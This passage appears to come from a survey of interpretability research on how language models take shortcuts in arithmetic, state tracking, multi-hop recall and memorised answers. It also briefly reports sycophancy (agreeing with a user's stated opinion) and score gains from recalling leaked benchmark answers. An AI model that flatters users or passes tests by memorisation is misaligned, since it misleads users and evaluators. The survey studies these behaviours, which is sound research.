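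In Llama-3-8B, such swaps on additions produced exactly the intended number 51% of the time for the units digit, 33% for tens and 68.5% for hundreds. In Llama-3-70B, the rates were 24%, 15% and 33.5%. The digits were only partly separated. In Llama-3-8B, swapping the units neurons raised the probability of the intended answer by 30.9 percentage points, but also raised that of an answer with a changed tens digit by 10.6 points.

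The digit circuits are also large. In Llama-3-8B, an average of 60.3% of the MLP neurons in a layer belonged to one of them, so the digits are separated much more by function than by location. The main experiments used only problems without carrying, where each digit of the sum can be computed independently, but Baeumel and colleagues report that additions with carrying use the same mechanisms.

In 2025, the AI company Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku by linking its interpretable features into circuits. According to Baeumel and colleagues' summary of the result, one path estimates the rough size of a sum, and a separate path works out its last digit. Together, the paths determine the sum if the estimate narrows it to ten consecutive numbers. For example, if one path places 47 + 36 between 78 and 87 and the other gives a last digit of 3, the answer must be 83.

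Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, instead divides addition into stages by layer. Yan trained probes on the last position of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and found the following sequence:

- By layer 14, a probe could recognise the form of a problem (for example, whether the two numbers were the same).
- By layer 19, probes could detect carries and identify the sum almost perfectly.
- After about layer 28, probes could reliably read each digit of the sum.
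- Between layers 23 and 31, the logit lens first ranked the correct answer at the top.

The boundary between the second and third stages is doubtful. The probes for the sum distinguished between numbers in a narrow range, such as 500 to 509, which differ only in their last digit, so they were already decoding a digit by layer 19. Yan also did not intervene on the model, so the results show when information becomes readable but not whether the model uses it in that order.

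### The same neurons in symbols, words and code

If a model has a general method for arithmetic, it should use the same components however a problem is written, though its accuracy may still vary. In Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Llama-3-8B solved 96.9% of multiplications written as Python code, 75.4% of those written in symbols and 65.3% of those written as word problems.

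The researchers ranked the neurons in the later MLPs separately for each form and kept those that ranked highly in all three. The lists overlapped most when they contained the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer. For addition and subtraction, taking about 100 to 500 neurons per layer from each list gave a shared set that could perform nearly all of the late MLPs' function. Removing the shared neurons quickly destroyed performance, but removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

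Naganna and colleagues then took calculations that the model got right in one form and wrong in another, and copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. When the failed problem was symbolic, this corrected more than 97% of failures in addition and subtraction and 80–85% in multiplication. Copying the activity of random neurons corrected almost none.

They conclude that the failures come from the activity of a shared circuit rather than from the use of different circuits. But these neurons write the answer, and both runs have the same correct answer. Copying the neurons' activity from the successful run would therefore supply that answer even if the failure began earlier, for example in heads that did not deliver the right numbers. The experiment shows that the shared neurons can produce the answer in either form, but not where the error arose.

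There is also less evidence that the neurons follow the same rules in each form. Only 30.6% of the shared neurons in Llama-3-8B were assigned exactly the same set of rule types in all three forms (53.9% for addition and 20–25% for the other operations). Many of the rest matched partly, with an average overlap of 0.75 between two forms on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Where the accounts agree and conflict

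The studies agree fairly well on depth, even though their methods differ.

| Study | Model | What happens | Layers | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nikankin and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | A probe can read the answer | from 16 | 0.50 |
| Naganna and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | A probe is right more than half the time | from 19 | 0.59 |
| Baeumel and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Swapping neurons changes single digits | 15–24 | 0.47–0.75 |
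| Yan | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | The logit lens first ranks the answer at the top | 23–31 | 0.72–0.97 |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J | MLPs build a representation of the sum | 14–18 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J | MLPs turn it into an answer | 19–27 | 0.68–0.96 |

The sum becomes readable in the middle of Llama-3-8B, well before the lens shows it. The lens alone would make the calculation seem to happen in the last third of the network.

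Individual neurons can also fit more than one of these accounts. A neuron that responds to results ending in 8 follows a digit rule, and its response repeats every ten numbers, as it would if the neuron took its input from a circle with $T = 10$. It could equally belong to a circuit for the units digit. Similarly, a neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 could be part of a path that estimates rough size. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the important neurons in GPT-J respond periodically, most often with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100.

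The rotation and bag-of-heuristics accounts conflict over whether the model represents the whole sum before reading the answer from it. In the rotation account, it does. In GPT-J, neurons before layer 19 depend mainly on the two separate numbers, while later ones depend mainly on their sum. If the model used only a bag of heuristics, each neuron could contribute to the answer without this intermediate result.

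Some of the heuristics probably depend on a representation of the sum computed by earlier neurons. A single neuron can estimate the size of a result from a weighted sum of the two numbers, but it is harder for one to detect whether the result ends in 8. A direct test in Llama-3-8B would replace only the representation of the sum, around layer 18, and check whether the later neurons for ranges, digits and remainders all switched to the new sum.

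In these accounts, the neurons that follow simple rules are in the same layers that produce the right answer, and they are a large part of how the model produces it. None of the accounts describes a layer of heuristics overriding a layer of correct calculation.

### Odd and even swaps

In a task with many steps, a rule of thumb can narrow down the answer early and leave the rest to another procedure. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained language models, mostly versions of Pythia with 160 million parameters, to follow up to 100 reorderings in a row of three or five objects and give the order after each one.

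Five objects can stand in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders. Any reordering is a series of swaps of two objects, and the number of swaps needed to reach a given order is either always odd or always even, a property called parity. Half of the 120 orders have even parity and half have odd parity, so a model that computes only the parity can rule out 60 orders but still has only a 1 in 60 chance of picking the right one.

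Parity is easy to compute because it doesn't depend on the sequence of the steps. The model only needs to count the steps with odd parity and check whether the total is odd or even. The full order of the objects is harder to find because it can depend on the sequence. Swapping the objects in positions 1 and 2 and then those in positions 2 and 3 gives a different result from doing the second swap first.

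Li and colleagues found that the models solved the task in two ways. Some used what they call an associative algorithm, which combines each pair of neighbouring steps into one reordering, then combines neighbouring reorderings, and so on. Each reordering covers 2 steps after one layer, 4 after two and 8 after three, so seven layers are enough for 100 steps ($2^7 = 128$). This works because the steps can be grouped in any way as long as their sequence stays the same.

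Other models computed the parity in early layers and then used a similar combining procedure to choose among the remaining orders. Only these models had "parity heads", attention heads that attend mainly to the odd steps. In models trained on five objects, the clearest such head favoured odd steps at 83.6% of the sequence lengths tested, compared with at most 5.9% for any head in a purely associative model.

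Li and colleagues used patching to find when the parity models had finished computing parity. They changed the first step of a sequence and then restored the original states at earlier positions. After roughly layers 3 to 5, restoring them no longer corrected the parity of the answer, although it could still correct other aspects of the order. In the associative models, parity and order changed together. The researchers caution that these patterns match what the algorithms would produce but do not prove that the models use exactly these algorithms.

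The purely associative models learned faster and generally stayed accurate on longer sequences. When the parity models failed on long sequences, they often still got the parity right, so the rule of thumb kept working and the failure was in choosing among the remaining orders. Removing the parity heads from such a model would probably make it worse, because the rest of its method depends on them.

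The order of the training data alone could determine which method a model learned. Similarly, Liao and Liang found that random seeds determined which rule a model followed for the latest value. GPT-2 models were split about evenly between the associative and parity methods. Pythia models tended to learn the associative method if they had already been trained on ordinary text, and the parity method otherwise.

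Li and colleagues could also influence which method a model learned. Pretrained Pythia models consistently learned the parity method when they were trained to predict parity before the full task. Rewarding an early layer for encoding parity had the same effect. Initially untrained models always learned the associative method if they were first trained to predict the next item in artificial documents with a statistical structure. Training them first on random documents did not change the proportion that learned each method.

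### Objects in boxes

Models trained only on ordinary text may use neither method. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave pretrained models descriptions of seven boxes and their contents, followed by instructions to add, remove or move objects. The models then had to complete a sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". The main results are for CodeLlama-13B.

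If the model updated a representation of all the boxes as it read, its final state should show where every object was. Probes that predicted which box held each object were right less than 30% of the time for objects mentioned in the text, compared with about 12% by chance. Probes that predicted whether an object was in the queried box were right almost 90% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance. The model therefore seems to collect information about a box only when that box is queried.

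Tang and colleagues also conclude that the model gathers the relevant changes in parallel. It does not seem to work through them one layer at a time, because then a box's earlier contents should be readable in earlier layers than its final contents, and they found no such pattern. Unlike Li and colleagues' reorderings, these texts name the right objects, so the model can often answer by retrieving names instead of calculating a new state.

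This approach needs a way to leave out removed objects. The model marks a removed object with a signal at the object's name, and erasing this signal in early layers made the model list the object again. Probes could read the removal even more accurately at the box number. But erasing it there had no effect on whether the model listed the object, so the model apparently does not use that information.

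A signal at the object's name can mark the object as removed without specifying which box it was removed from. In the original test, each object appears in only one box, so a model that ignores removed objects everywhere always gets the right answer. This shortcut should fail when the box matters, so Tang and colleagues wrote 300 examples of each of three new situations. The table shows how often the models wrongly left the object out.

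| Situation | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The text says to remove a hat from box 0, but the hat is in box 3 | 84% | 49% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 both contain a pill, and the text removes the one in box 0 | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes a peach from box 1 and then puts it in box 0 | 62% | 1% |

The hat example is ambiguous, because a reader might think the box number is a mistake and remove the hat anyway. The pill example has only one sensible answer, and the larger model made the error on it about half as often as the smaller one.

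Erasing the removal signal in the single best layer restored the missing object in 66% of CodeLlama's errors with the hat and 73% of those with the pill, but only 24% of those with the peach. The peach really was removed and then returned, so the model has to put the two instructions in order, and erasing the signal does not give it a way to do that.

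## Recalling an answer instead of working it out

A model can also skip the reasoning because it has learned to associate a question directly with its answer. This shortcut is harder to detect than agreement with a mistaken user, because the recalled answer is often correct, and relying on the shortcut more can even raise a model's accuracy. To tell recall from reasoning, researchers have to change the question so that the recalled answer becomes wrong, or look for intermediate steps inside the network.

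### Two routes through a two-step question

A model can complete the prompt "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" by first identifying the performer, John Lennon, and then recalling his spouse, Yoko Ono. Lennon is the bridge entity, which links the two facts. But "Imagine" and "Yoko Ono" also appear together in many texts, so a model could recall her name directly from the song title.

*Opening the Black Box*, a survey of research on multi-step reasoning (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), calls this direct route a factual shortcut. It describes work by Ju and colleagues (2024), who traced the route to "shortcut neurons" that link the first entity to the last. Ju and colleagues were studying knowledge editing, in which researchers change a single fact stored in a model. Suppose an edit changes the stored performer of "Imagine" to someone else. A model that takes both steps should now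 name that person's spouse, while a model with a direct link would still answer "Yoko Ono". Both models would have answered correctly before the edit.

Another way to test for two-step reasoning is to use only questions for which the model is unlikely to have learned a direct link to the answer. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, distinguish two kinds of shortcut. In their example, a model must name the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. It might answer "United States" because it often appears near her name, or because it is a common answer to questions that ask for a country. The researchers found that 85% of the questions in an earlier dataset were open to such shortcuts.

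For their own test, they searched about 4.8 billion documents and kept only questions whose first entity and answer never appeared in the same document. They also excluded questions that a model might answer without seeing the first entity. They tested each of 41 models on questions where it knew both facts, without letting it write down the bridge entity. The best models answered over 80% correctly when the bridge entity was a country, but only about 5% when it was a year. Only 166 of the 7,232 questions have a country as the bridge entity, so the result for countries comes from a small sample.

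So models can combine two facts internally, but not consistently. An earlier study, *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024), also found strong evidence of the two-step route for some types of question, where models used it on more than 80% of prompts. Larger models were better at the first step but not at the second. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that the ability barely emerges in a simple task about birth years, even in a model with 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens. Most of the models tested did little better than guessing.

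### The layers of the two-step route

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for the layers at which the bridge entity and the answer appear. They first removed questions that a model could answer from an incomplete prompt, such as "The spouse of Imagine is". Then they used Patchscopes, which inserts an internal state into a second prompt that gets the model to describe what the state represents. If the state at "Imagine" makes the model write about John Lennon, that state encodes the bridge entity. Patchscopes can detect entities in early layers, where the logit lens often fails.

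The table shows the average layer at which each entity first became readable, for questions the model answered correctly and for those it got wrong despite knowing both facts. The researchers read the bridge entity at the end of the first entity's name and the answer at the last position in the prompt.

| Model | Number of layers | Bridge entity, correct | Bridge entity, incorrect | Answer, correct | Answer, incorrect |
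|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 16.2 | 17.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 16.9 | 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 17.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 30.7 | 35.9 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 14.1 | 13.6 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 13.5 | 17.2 |

On correctly answered questions, the bridge entity appeared at relative depths of 0.14 to 0.34 and the answer at 0.38 to 0.51. Biran and colleagues argue that models fail when the bridge entity appears too late, because the remaining layers may not store the second fact. The results for Llama 3 8B fit this explanation well, but in Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier on questions the models got wrong than on those they got right.

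To test the explanation, the researchers copied a state from a later layer back into an earlier one and let the model continue, which gave it more layers to finish. For up to 66% of the questions the model had answered incorrectly, at least one choice of layers produced the correct answer. This shows that the model often had the necessary knowledge, but the figure overstates how many failures occurred because the model ran out of layers. The researchers tried many pairs of layers for each question and counted any success, so some of the correct answers could be luck.

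Patchscopes found the bridge entity in only 46–75% of the correctly answered questions. In the rest, the model may have used a direct association that the filter missed, or Patchscopes may have failed to read the state. In Llama 3 8B, the figure was 46% for both correct and incorrect answers, so finding the bridge entity does not show that the model used it.

### Answers that appear before the bridge entity

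Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Layer-Order Inversion* that a model's final answer can become readable before the first bridge entity, which could not happen if the model always worked through the facts in order. They tested questions with two to four steps, using only those where the model answered both the whole question and each step correctly. In Llama 3 8B, the answer to four-step questions became readable at layer 4.2 on average, before the first bridge entity at layer 5.6. For two-step questions, the first bridge entity came first, at layer 4.6 on average, and the answer followed at layer 10.1.

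An early reading like this could be a guess. If the last words of a question ask for a continent, there are few possible answers, and Patchscopes may produce the right one without using the rest of the question. But the researchers also ran a patching experiment. They added noise to the first entity, which the question is about, and copied the resulting states into a normal run, one position and layer at a time. In GPT-J, disturbing the last few tokens in early layers lowered the correct answer's probability more than disturbing the first entity's position, and the effect grew with the number of steps. In Llama 3 8B, disturbing the last tokens had much less effect.

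The noise was in the first entity, so the states at the last tokens could change only by carrying information about that entity. GPT-J therefore used this information at the end of the prompt very early, as a direct association would require. Liu and colleagues compare the signal to intuition and suggest that weaker models depend on it more. They tested only two models, so this is a reasonable guess rather than an established pattern. The experiment also doesn't show that the early signal was already the answer, since it could have been the entity's name, which a later computation would then use.

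Researchers can be surer that a model is recalling an answer if they control its training data. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an 8-layer transformer on invented facts. They taught it all the individual facts but only some of the two-step combinations, which were built from a subset of those facts. The model was soon almost perfect on the combinations it had seen. At that stage, replacing the state for the bridge entity with a state for the same entity from another fact usually made the answer wrong. The model had memorised each combination separately instead of using a general representation of the entity.

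With further training, these replacements began to work and the model began to answer new combinations, but it still failed when the second step used a fact that had appeared in training only on its own. The model had already identified the bridge entity by layer 5 in these cases, so the problem lay in the upper layers. When a question involves one fact, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only have to pass it on. The upper layers therefore never learn to look up that fact themselves, which the second step requires. When only the upper layers were trained further to look up these facts, the model answered many more of the new combinations, which supports this explanation.

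### Higher scores from wrong rewards

A model may also have memorised answers to entire test problems. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is meant to improve a model's reasoning by rewarding it when a program confirms its final answer. But Shao and colleagues (2025) found that Qwen2.5-Math models improved on standard mathematics tests even when they were rewarded at random or for wrong answers. Such rewards cannot teach a model which answers are right, so the improvement must have come from something the model had already learned.

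Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Spurious Rewards Paradox* that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored higher after training with wrong rewards because it remembered the tests. To check for memorised problems, they gave the model only the beginning of a problem, before and after the training, and measured how well it could complete the text and give the answer. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems that the model had probably seen in pretraining, its completions improved sharply for the problems it got wrong before the training and right afterwards. They did not improve on LiveMathBench, which the researchers treat as free of leaked problems. Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B showed no sign of having memorised the tests, and their scores stayed low after the same kind of training.

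Yan and colleagues also measured perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text predictable. Let $p_1, \ldots, p_n$ be the probabilities that the model gives to the $n$ tokens of an answer, each based on the problem and the answer's earlier tokens. The perplexity of the answer is then

$$(p_1\, p_2 \cdots p_n)^{-1/n}.$$

Perplexity is lower when a model gives the tokens of a text higher probabilities, and it is 2 if every token gets a probability of 0.5. On MATH-500, the perplexity of the correct answers fell during Qwen's training, while that of the full text rose. Both rose in Llama and OLMo. The researchers conclude that Qwen became worse at modelling the problems and better at retrieving their answers.

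The full text became less predictable in all three models, so this is probably a general side effect of training with bad rewards. The falling perplexity of the answer is more informative, because a correct answer that becomes more predictable directly from the problem suggests recall. This evidence is stronger when the problem is too hard to solve without written steps, since the model might simply have calculated the answer to an easy problem.

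### The proposed circuit

Yan and colleagues propose that the MLPs in layers 18 to 20 of 28 (relative depth 0.64 to 0.71) trigger the retrieval of a memorised answer, and that layers 21 and later then adapt the network's representations to this signal.

Part of the evidence comes from patching, in which the researchers copied activations from the trained model into the original one, layer by layer, and measured how much of the accuracy gain this restored. Patching MLPs restored more than patching attention heads. Recovery was high up to layer 20 and dropped abruptly at layer 21. In Llama, recovery was very low at every layer.

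Patching MLPs in the early layers already gave high recovery, so the curve shows only that the useful signal can enter anywhere before layer 21. It gives no reason to single out layers 18 to 20. Llama is also a weak control for the location, because its accuracy had barely improved, leaving little to recover. A better comparison would be a Qwen model that had improved on problems it had never seen.

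The evidence for the adapting layers is also indirect. The researchers replaced parts of each MLP's weights with uninformative values and measured how much the model's output changed. For two of the three weight matrices, the effect peaked at layers 21 and 22. They interpret this peak as showing where training changed the weights most, but the test measures how much the output depends on those weights. Comparing the weights before and after training would measure the change directly.

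Resetting layers to their original weights gives stronger evidence. On the MATH-500 problems that had changed from wrong to right, the trained model scored 98%. Resetting the MLPs in layers 18 to 20 lowered its score to 86%, and resetting those in layers 21 and 22 lowered it to 92%. On MinervaMath, another test that the model had probably seen, the same resets lowered the score from 88% to 72% and 78%. They hardly affected problems that the model had always solved. The first reset covers three layers and the second only two, so part of the difference between them may come from the number of layers. The new weights in layers 18 to 22 were not enough on their own to produce the improvement, since keeping only those gave 46% on MinervaMath, less than the original model's 50%.

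### Did the model memorise these answers?

Yan and colleagues labelled a problem as leaked if the original model got it wrong and the trained model got it right. This is only indirect evidence that the model memorised the answer, because a trained model can also get a new problem right by reasoning better, by formatting its answer correctly or by chance.

The reset experiments cast doubt on the label. The original model scored 78% on the supposedly leaked MATH-500 problems, although the researchers had selected them because it got them wrong. The researchers suggest that it had already memorised some of the answers. It may also have usually been able to solve these problems and failed the first time by chance. If so, many of the changes from wrong to right were not effects of the training.

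The label also affects the probe results. A probe at layer 20 best distinguished leaked problems from those the model had always solved, which the researchers take as support for their circuit. But problems that a model once failed are harder on average than problems it has always solved, so the probe may be detecting difficulty rather than leakage.

Their main example can also be read another way. The task is to find $a+b$ when $-4 < 2(x-1) < 8$ is rewritten as $a < x < b$. In the successful attempt, the model derives $-1 < x < 5$ and adds the two bounds to get 4. In the failed attempt, it writes a short program that adds 1 to the lower bound but not to the upper one, which gives 3. Yan and colleagues attribute the failure to a weak recall signal at layer 19. However, the wrong answer follows from the mistake in the program, and the weaker signal for "4" may result from that mistake.

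The researchers also tried to control recall by scaling ten neurons in a layer up or down. At layer 18, suppressing them lowered accuracy on the contaminated tests by 3.8 points, and amplifying them raised it by 4.4. Scaling them had no consistent effect on the clean test. This is some evidence that the neurons matter more for familiar problems. But the researchers favoured neurons that promote the correct answer's tokens, so amplifying them could raise accuracy however the model reached that answer.

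A further test across all 28 layers gave much noisier results. Scores ranged from 32.5% to 57.5%, all in multiples of 2.5%, which is consistent with a test of 40 problems. The highest score came from a layer well before layer 18. With this much variation, changes of about 4 points are weak evidence for singling out a particular layer.

In a more selective test, the researchers suppressed 50 neurons in layer 19 only when a probe flagged a problem as leaked. The probe flagged 79 of the 128 MATH-500 problems that had changed from wrong to right, and none of the 100 LiveMathBench problems. Suppression made 19 of the 128 answers wrong again, while the other 109 remained correct. The probe might be detecting the style of a familiar test rather than leakage, but the result suggests that some of the gains depended on these neurons.

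The location also does not clearly carry over to a newer model. Qwen3-8B could complete many of the test problems from memory, but its patching curve resembled those of Llama and OLMo. The measure that peaked at layers 21 and 22 in Qwen2.5-Math-7B peaked at layer 33 in Qwen3-8B.

Changing the numbers in each problem would test memorisation more directly, because a model that recalls the old answer would then be wrong. Repeating the resets on both the original and changed problems would show whether layers 18 to 20 matter only when the original answer is correct.

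### A direction between recall and reasoning

Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, used a test with changed numbers to study recall more generally. They looked for a direction in the residual stream that separates questions that need reasoning from questions that need memory. At each layer $\ell$, they subtracted the average state for the memory questions from the average state for the reasoning questions:

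$$r_\ell = \bar h_\ell^{\text{reasoning}} - \bar h_\ell^{\text{memory}}.$$

These states come from the last token of the question, before the model began to answer. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, this direction separated the two kinds of question most clearly in the middle layers. The pattern was similar before and after instruction tuning in three of the four model families, so it probably arises in pretraining.

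The direction may partly represent whether a question involves mathematics rather than how much reasoning it needs. Hong and colleagues had GPT-4o score how much reasoning each question needed, and told it to add 0.5 points if the question contained numbers and 0.3 for each calculation. A direction that only detected mathematics would therefore match these scores well. The actual direction separated questions across several subjects and languages, but many of the reasoning questions in every language were mathematical.

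To test whether the direction affects behaviour, the researchers added a multiple of it, $\alpha r_\ell$, to the states in one layer. A positive $\alpha$ should favour reasoning, and a negative $\alpha$ should favour memory. With a positive $\alpha$ tuned separately for each dataset, accuracy rose by 0.8 to 4.1 points on the GSM8K word problems and by 0.9 to 15.5 points on exam questions that needed reasoning. A negative $\alpha$ raised accuracy by 5.6 to 12.6 points on exam questions that needed memory.

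Hong and colleagues compared GSM8K with GSM-Symbolic, which keeps the form of GSM8K problems but changes details such as the numbers. When they pushed the models away from reasoning, accuracy fell more on the changed problems than on the originals. A slight push improved accuracy on the originals. We would expect this if the models partly remembered GSM8K. Both sets contain numbers, so a direction that only detects numbers would not readily explain the difference.

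Pushing a model's state towards reasoning does not always improve its answers. One question was about the speed of a sound wave after its frequency had been multiplied by four. Llama-3-8B answered that the speed would fall to a quarter, because its reasoning left out the fact that speed does not depend on frequency. After the researchers pushed its state towards memory, it answered correctly. In such cases, the model can get the right answer by recalling a fact, but a plausible, faulty argument overrides that recall.

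### Competing heads in long chains of reasoning

A model that writes out its reasoning can also produce a wrong step when the network is capable of producing the right one. In *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied tasks that repeat a simple operation many times, such as following a long series of actions by different people. They generated new names and numbers so the models could not rely on remembered answers. On a 50-step version of the action-following task, 78.6% of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's errors came from recalling the wrong name from the text.

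The researchers found that the heads that write the next token are mostly in layers 20 to 26 of 28, and that six of the ten most important were the same for correct and incorrect steps. Just before such an error, two of these heads still ranked both the correct token and the wrong one among their top candidates.

Earlier heads largely determined which token the model produced. Li and colleagues switched off one head at a time and found four heads, any one of which, when removed, raised the correct token's average probability by about 0.6. Three were in layer 0 and one was in layer 13 (relative depth 0.46). In new samples, removing such heads corrected many errors and mostly preserved steps that were already right. In the corrected steps, 14 of the 15 most important processing heads were the same as in steps the model had originally got right.

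This is good evidence that the model could already produce the correct step. The role of the harmful heads is less clear. The researchers suggest that these heads respond to local patterns, such as repetition, but zeroing a head in layer 0 changes the input to every later layer, so it could disrupt the wrong answer in many ways. Replacing the head's output with its average, or with its output from a correct step, would help show whether the head carries a specific misleading signal.

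The harmful heads also differ between errors, so Li and colleagues trained a small model to choose which heads to switch off whenever Qwen's next-token prediction seemed uncertain. Average accuracy on seven tasks rose from 41.7% to 48.5%. It reached 61.3% when they supplied the exact positions of the errors, so locating the errors was a large part of the difficulty.

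## Whether shortcuts sit at a predictable depth

If shortcuts took effect at about the same relative depth in every network, researchers could look for a new shortcut there instead of searching all the layers. The table lists the language-model cases in which researchers named particular layers. In the last column, "yes" means an intervention supports the location, and "weak" means the controls leave it in doubt.

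| Shortcut | Study | Model (layers) | Method | Entry layer | Answer layer | Relative depth | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's opinion | Chen and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B (32) | Patching | about 12 | 17 | 0.38, 0.53 | yes |
| User's opinion | Chen and colleagues | Mistral-7B (32) | Patching | before 18 | 18 | 0.56 | yes |
| User's opinion | Chen and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B (42) | Patching | before 28 | 28 | 0.67 | yes |
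| User's opinion | Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B (28) | Logit lens | – | about 22 | 0.79 | no |
| Other models' arguments | Kumarappan and Mujoo | Llama-3.1-8B (32) | Patching | 14 | – | 0.44 | yes |
| Wrong labels | Halawi and colleagues | GPT-J (28) | Logit lens, late heads zeroed | – | 13–14 | 0.46–0.50 | in part |
| Wrong labels | Halawi and colleagues | Pythia-6.9B (32) | Logit lens | – | 9 | 0.28 | no |
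| Actor's name | Eshuijs and colleagues | GPT-2 (12) | Path patching | 10–11 | – | 0.83–0.92 | yes |
| Option's name | Khan and colleagues | Laya (28) | Attention knockout | 14–17 | – | 0.50–0.61 | yes |
| Irrelevant number | Mishra and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B (28) | Head ablation | 16 | – | 0.57 | yes |
| Distracting clause | Qu and Gomes | Llama-3.3-70B (80) | Patching | 22–36 | – | 0.28–0.45 | yes |
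| Distracting clause | Qu and Gomes | Qwen2.5-14B (48) | Patching | 23–31 | – | 0.48–0.65 | yes |
| Last number stated | Liu | Llama-3.2-1B (16) | Head ablation | 10–15 | – | 0.63–0.94 | weak |
| Memorised answer | Yan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (28) | Resetting weights | 18–20 | – | 0.64–0.71 | weak |

The entries measure different things. For the distracting clauses, the range covers the layers over which correcting the problem text stops helping. For GPT-2, it covers the heads that turn the name into a label, although the first layer has already processed the name. But even the entries with firm causal evidence run from about 0.3 to 0.9 of the network's depth, which is most of the network.

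Sycophancy shows the most agreement on depth. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) reports adding a sycophancy direction to three models, one layer at a time. The range of effects was widest at layer 15 of 36 in SmolLM3-3B (0.42 of the model's depth), 13 of 32 in OLMo-3-7B (0.41) and 12 of 32 in Tülu-3-8B (0.38). Tülu-3-8B shares its base model with the Llama model in which the user's opinion enters at about layer 12, so two different methods point to about the same layer. However, the layers that increased sycophancy most were usually not the ones that reduced it most, so a single number per model doesn't capture the full pattern.

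### Where any answer becomes readable

The table lacks a baseline: the layer where an answer forms without a shortcut. In *The Shape of Wisdom*, Rana (2026) measured this layer in four models using 2,256 factual questions with 62 possible answers, such as countries and languages. For each answer, Rana averaged the last-position states across all questions where the model gave that answer. An answer counts as readable at a layer if the question's state is closer to that answer's average than to that of any other answer of the same kind.

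Readability jumped within a single layer in every model. In Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from 32% at layer 14 to 71% at layer 15. The table compares the layer of this jump with results for multiple-choice questions and with the layers where two shortcuts enter. Layer numbers may be off by one between columns because the researchers count layers differently.

| Model | Open factual questions | Multiple choice | Shortcut enters |
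|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) | 15 (0.47) | 17 (0.53) | about 12 (user's opinion) |
| Gemma-2-9B (42 layers) | 26 (0.62) | 28 (0.67) | before 28 (user's opinion) |
| Qwen2.5-7B (28 layers) | 20 (0.71) | – | 16 (irrelevant number) |
| Llama-3.2-1B (16 layers) | 10 (0.62) | – | – |

Models therefore form answers at considerably different depths, even with no misleading cue. Gemma's answer layer is deeper than Llama's for ordinary facts as well as for sycophantic replies.

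Wrong answers form in the same way as right ones. The models answered only 48–67% of the plain questions correctly, and Rana grouped the states by the answer given, right or wrong. Some wrong answers were near misses, where the model failed the open question but chose the right option in a multiple-choice version. In these cases, the right answer was already a close second at the layer of the jump, rather than a clear leader that later layers overturned.

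Rana also tested whether the models use these average states. For a wrongly answered question with state $h$, he replaced the state with

$$h' = h + (c_{\text{right}} - c_{\text{given}}),$$

where $c_{\text{right}}$ and $c_{\text{given}}$ are the averages for the right answer and the answer the model gave. At a relative depth of 0.9, this corrected 83–97% of the errors, while random moves of the same size corrected 2–4%. A change this large near the output could simply write in the answer. The contrast with earlier layers is more informative, because before the jump the same method corrected at most 1%.

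Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) directly compared right and wrong answers in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*. They studied determinants and integration by parts, where a model can do every calculation correctly but write one wrong plus or minus sign. They replayed the solutions of five models with 14 to 72 billion parameters and applied the logit lens just before the sign. In 70–100% of the errors, depending on the model and task, the wrong sign's lead over the correct one was largest in the last quarter of the network.

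Correct signs peaked equally late, except in Gemma-3-27B's determinants, where only 36% did. Looking only at errors would have suggested that something goes wrong in the last quarter, when that is simply where these models usually settle on a sign. (The peak is a biased measure, since the lens tends to show larger leads in later layers for any token. But the typical lead also stayed near or below zero until a relative depth of about 0.75.)

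### Early guesses and late refinement

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, studied more generally what a lens shows before an answer forms. They applied the tuned lens to GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B as the models continued Wikipedia passages. At Pythia's first layer, the ten most common tokens made up more than 75% of the top predictions, compared with about a third at the output. About 80% of these early predictions changed by the last layer. The early layers have little context, so they produce statistical guesses, which later layers refine.

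The layer where a token first becomes the top prediction also depends on the kind of token. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3-8B, which both have 32 layers, words such as "the" became the top prediction around layer 5, and nouns and verbs closer to layer 20. Correct one-token facts appeared around layer 15 in Pythia and layer 20 in Llama, but the first token of a longer answer appeared only around layer 25 in both. A short, common shortcut answer could therefore appear before a longer correct one even if neither interfered with the other.

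On tasks with fixed answer options, the models usually ranked the valid options highest by the first half of the network and chose between them in the second half. Gupta and colleagues tested this by copying an internal state from a sentiment task into a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with a letter from A to D when they copied the state at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they copied it after the transition between the two stages.

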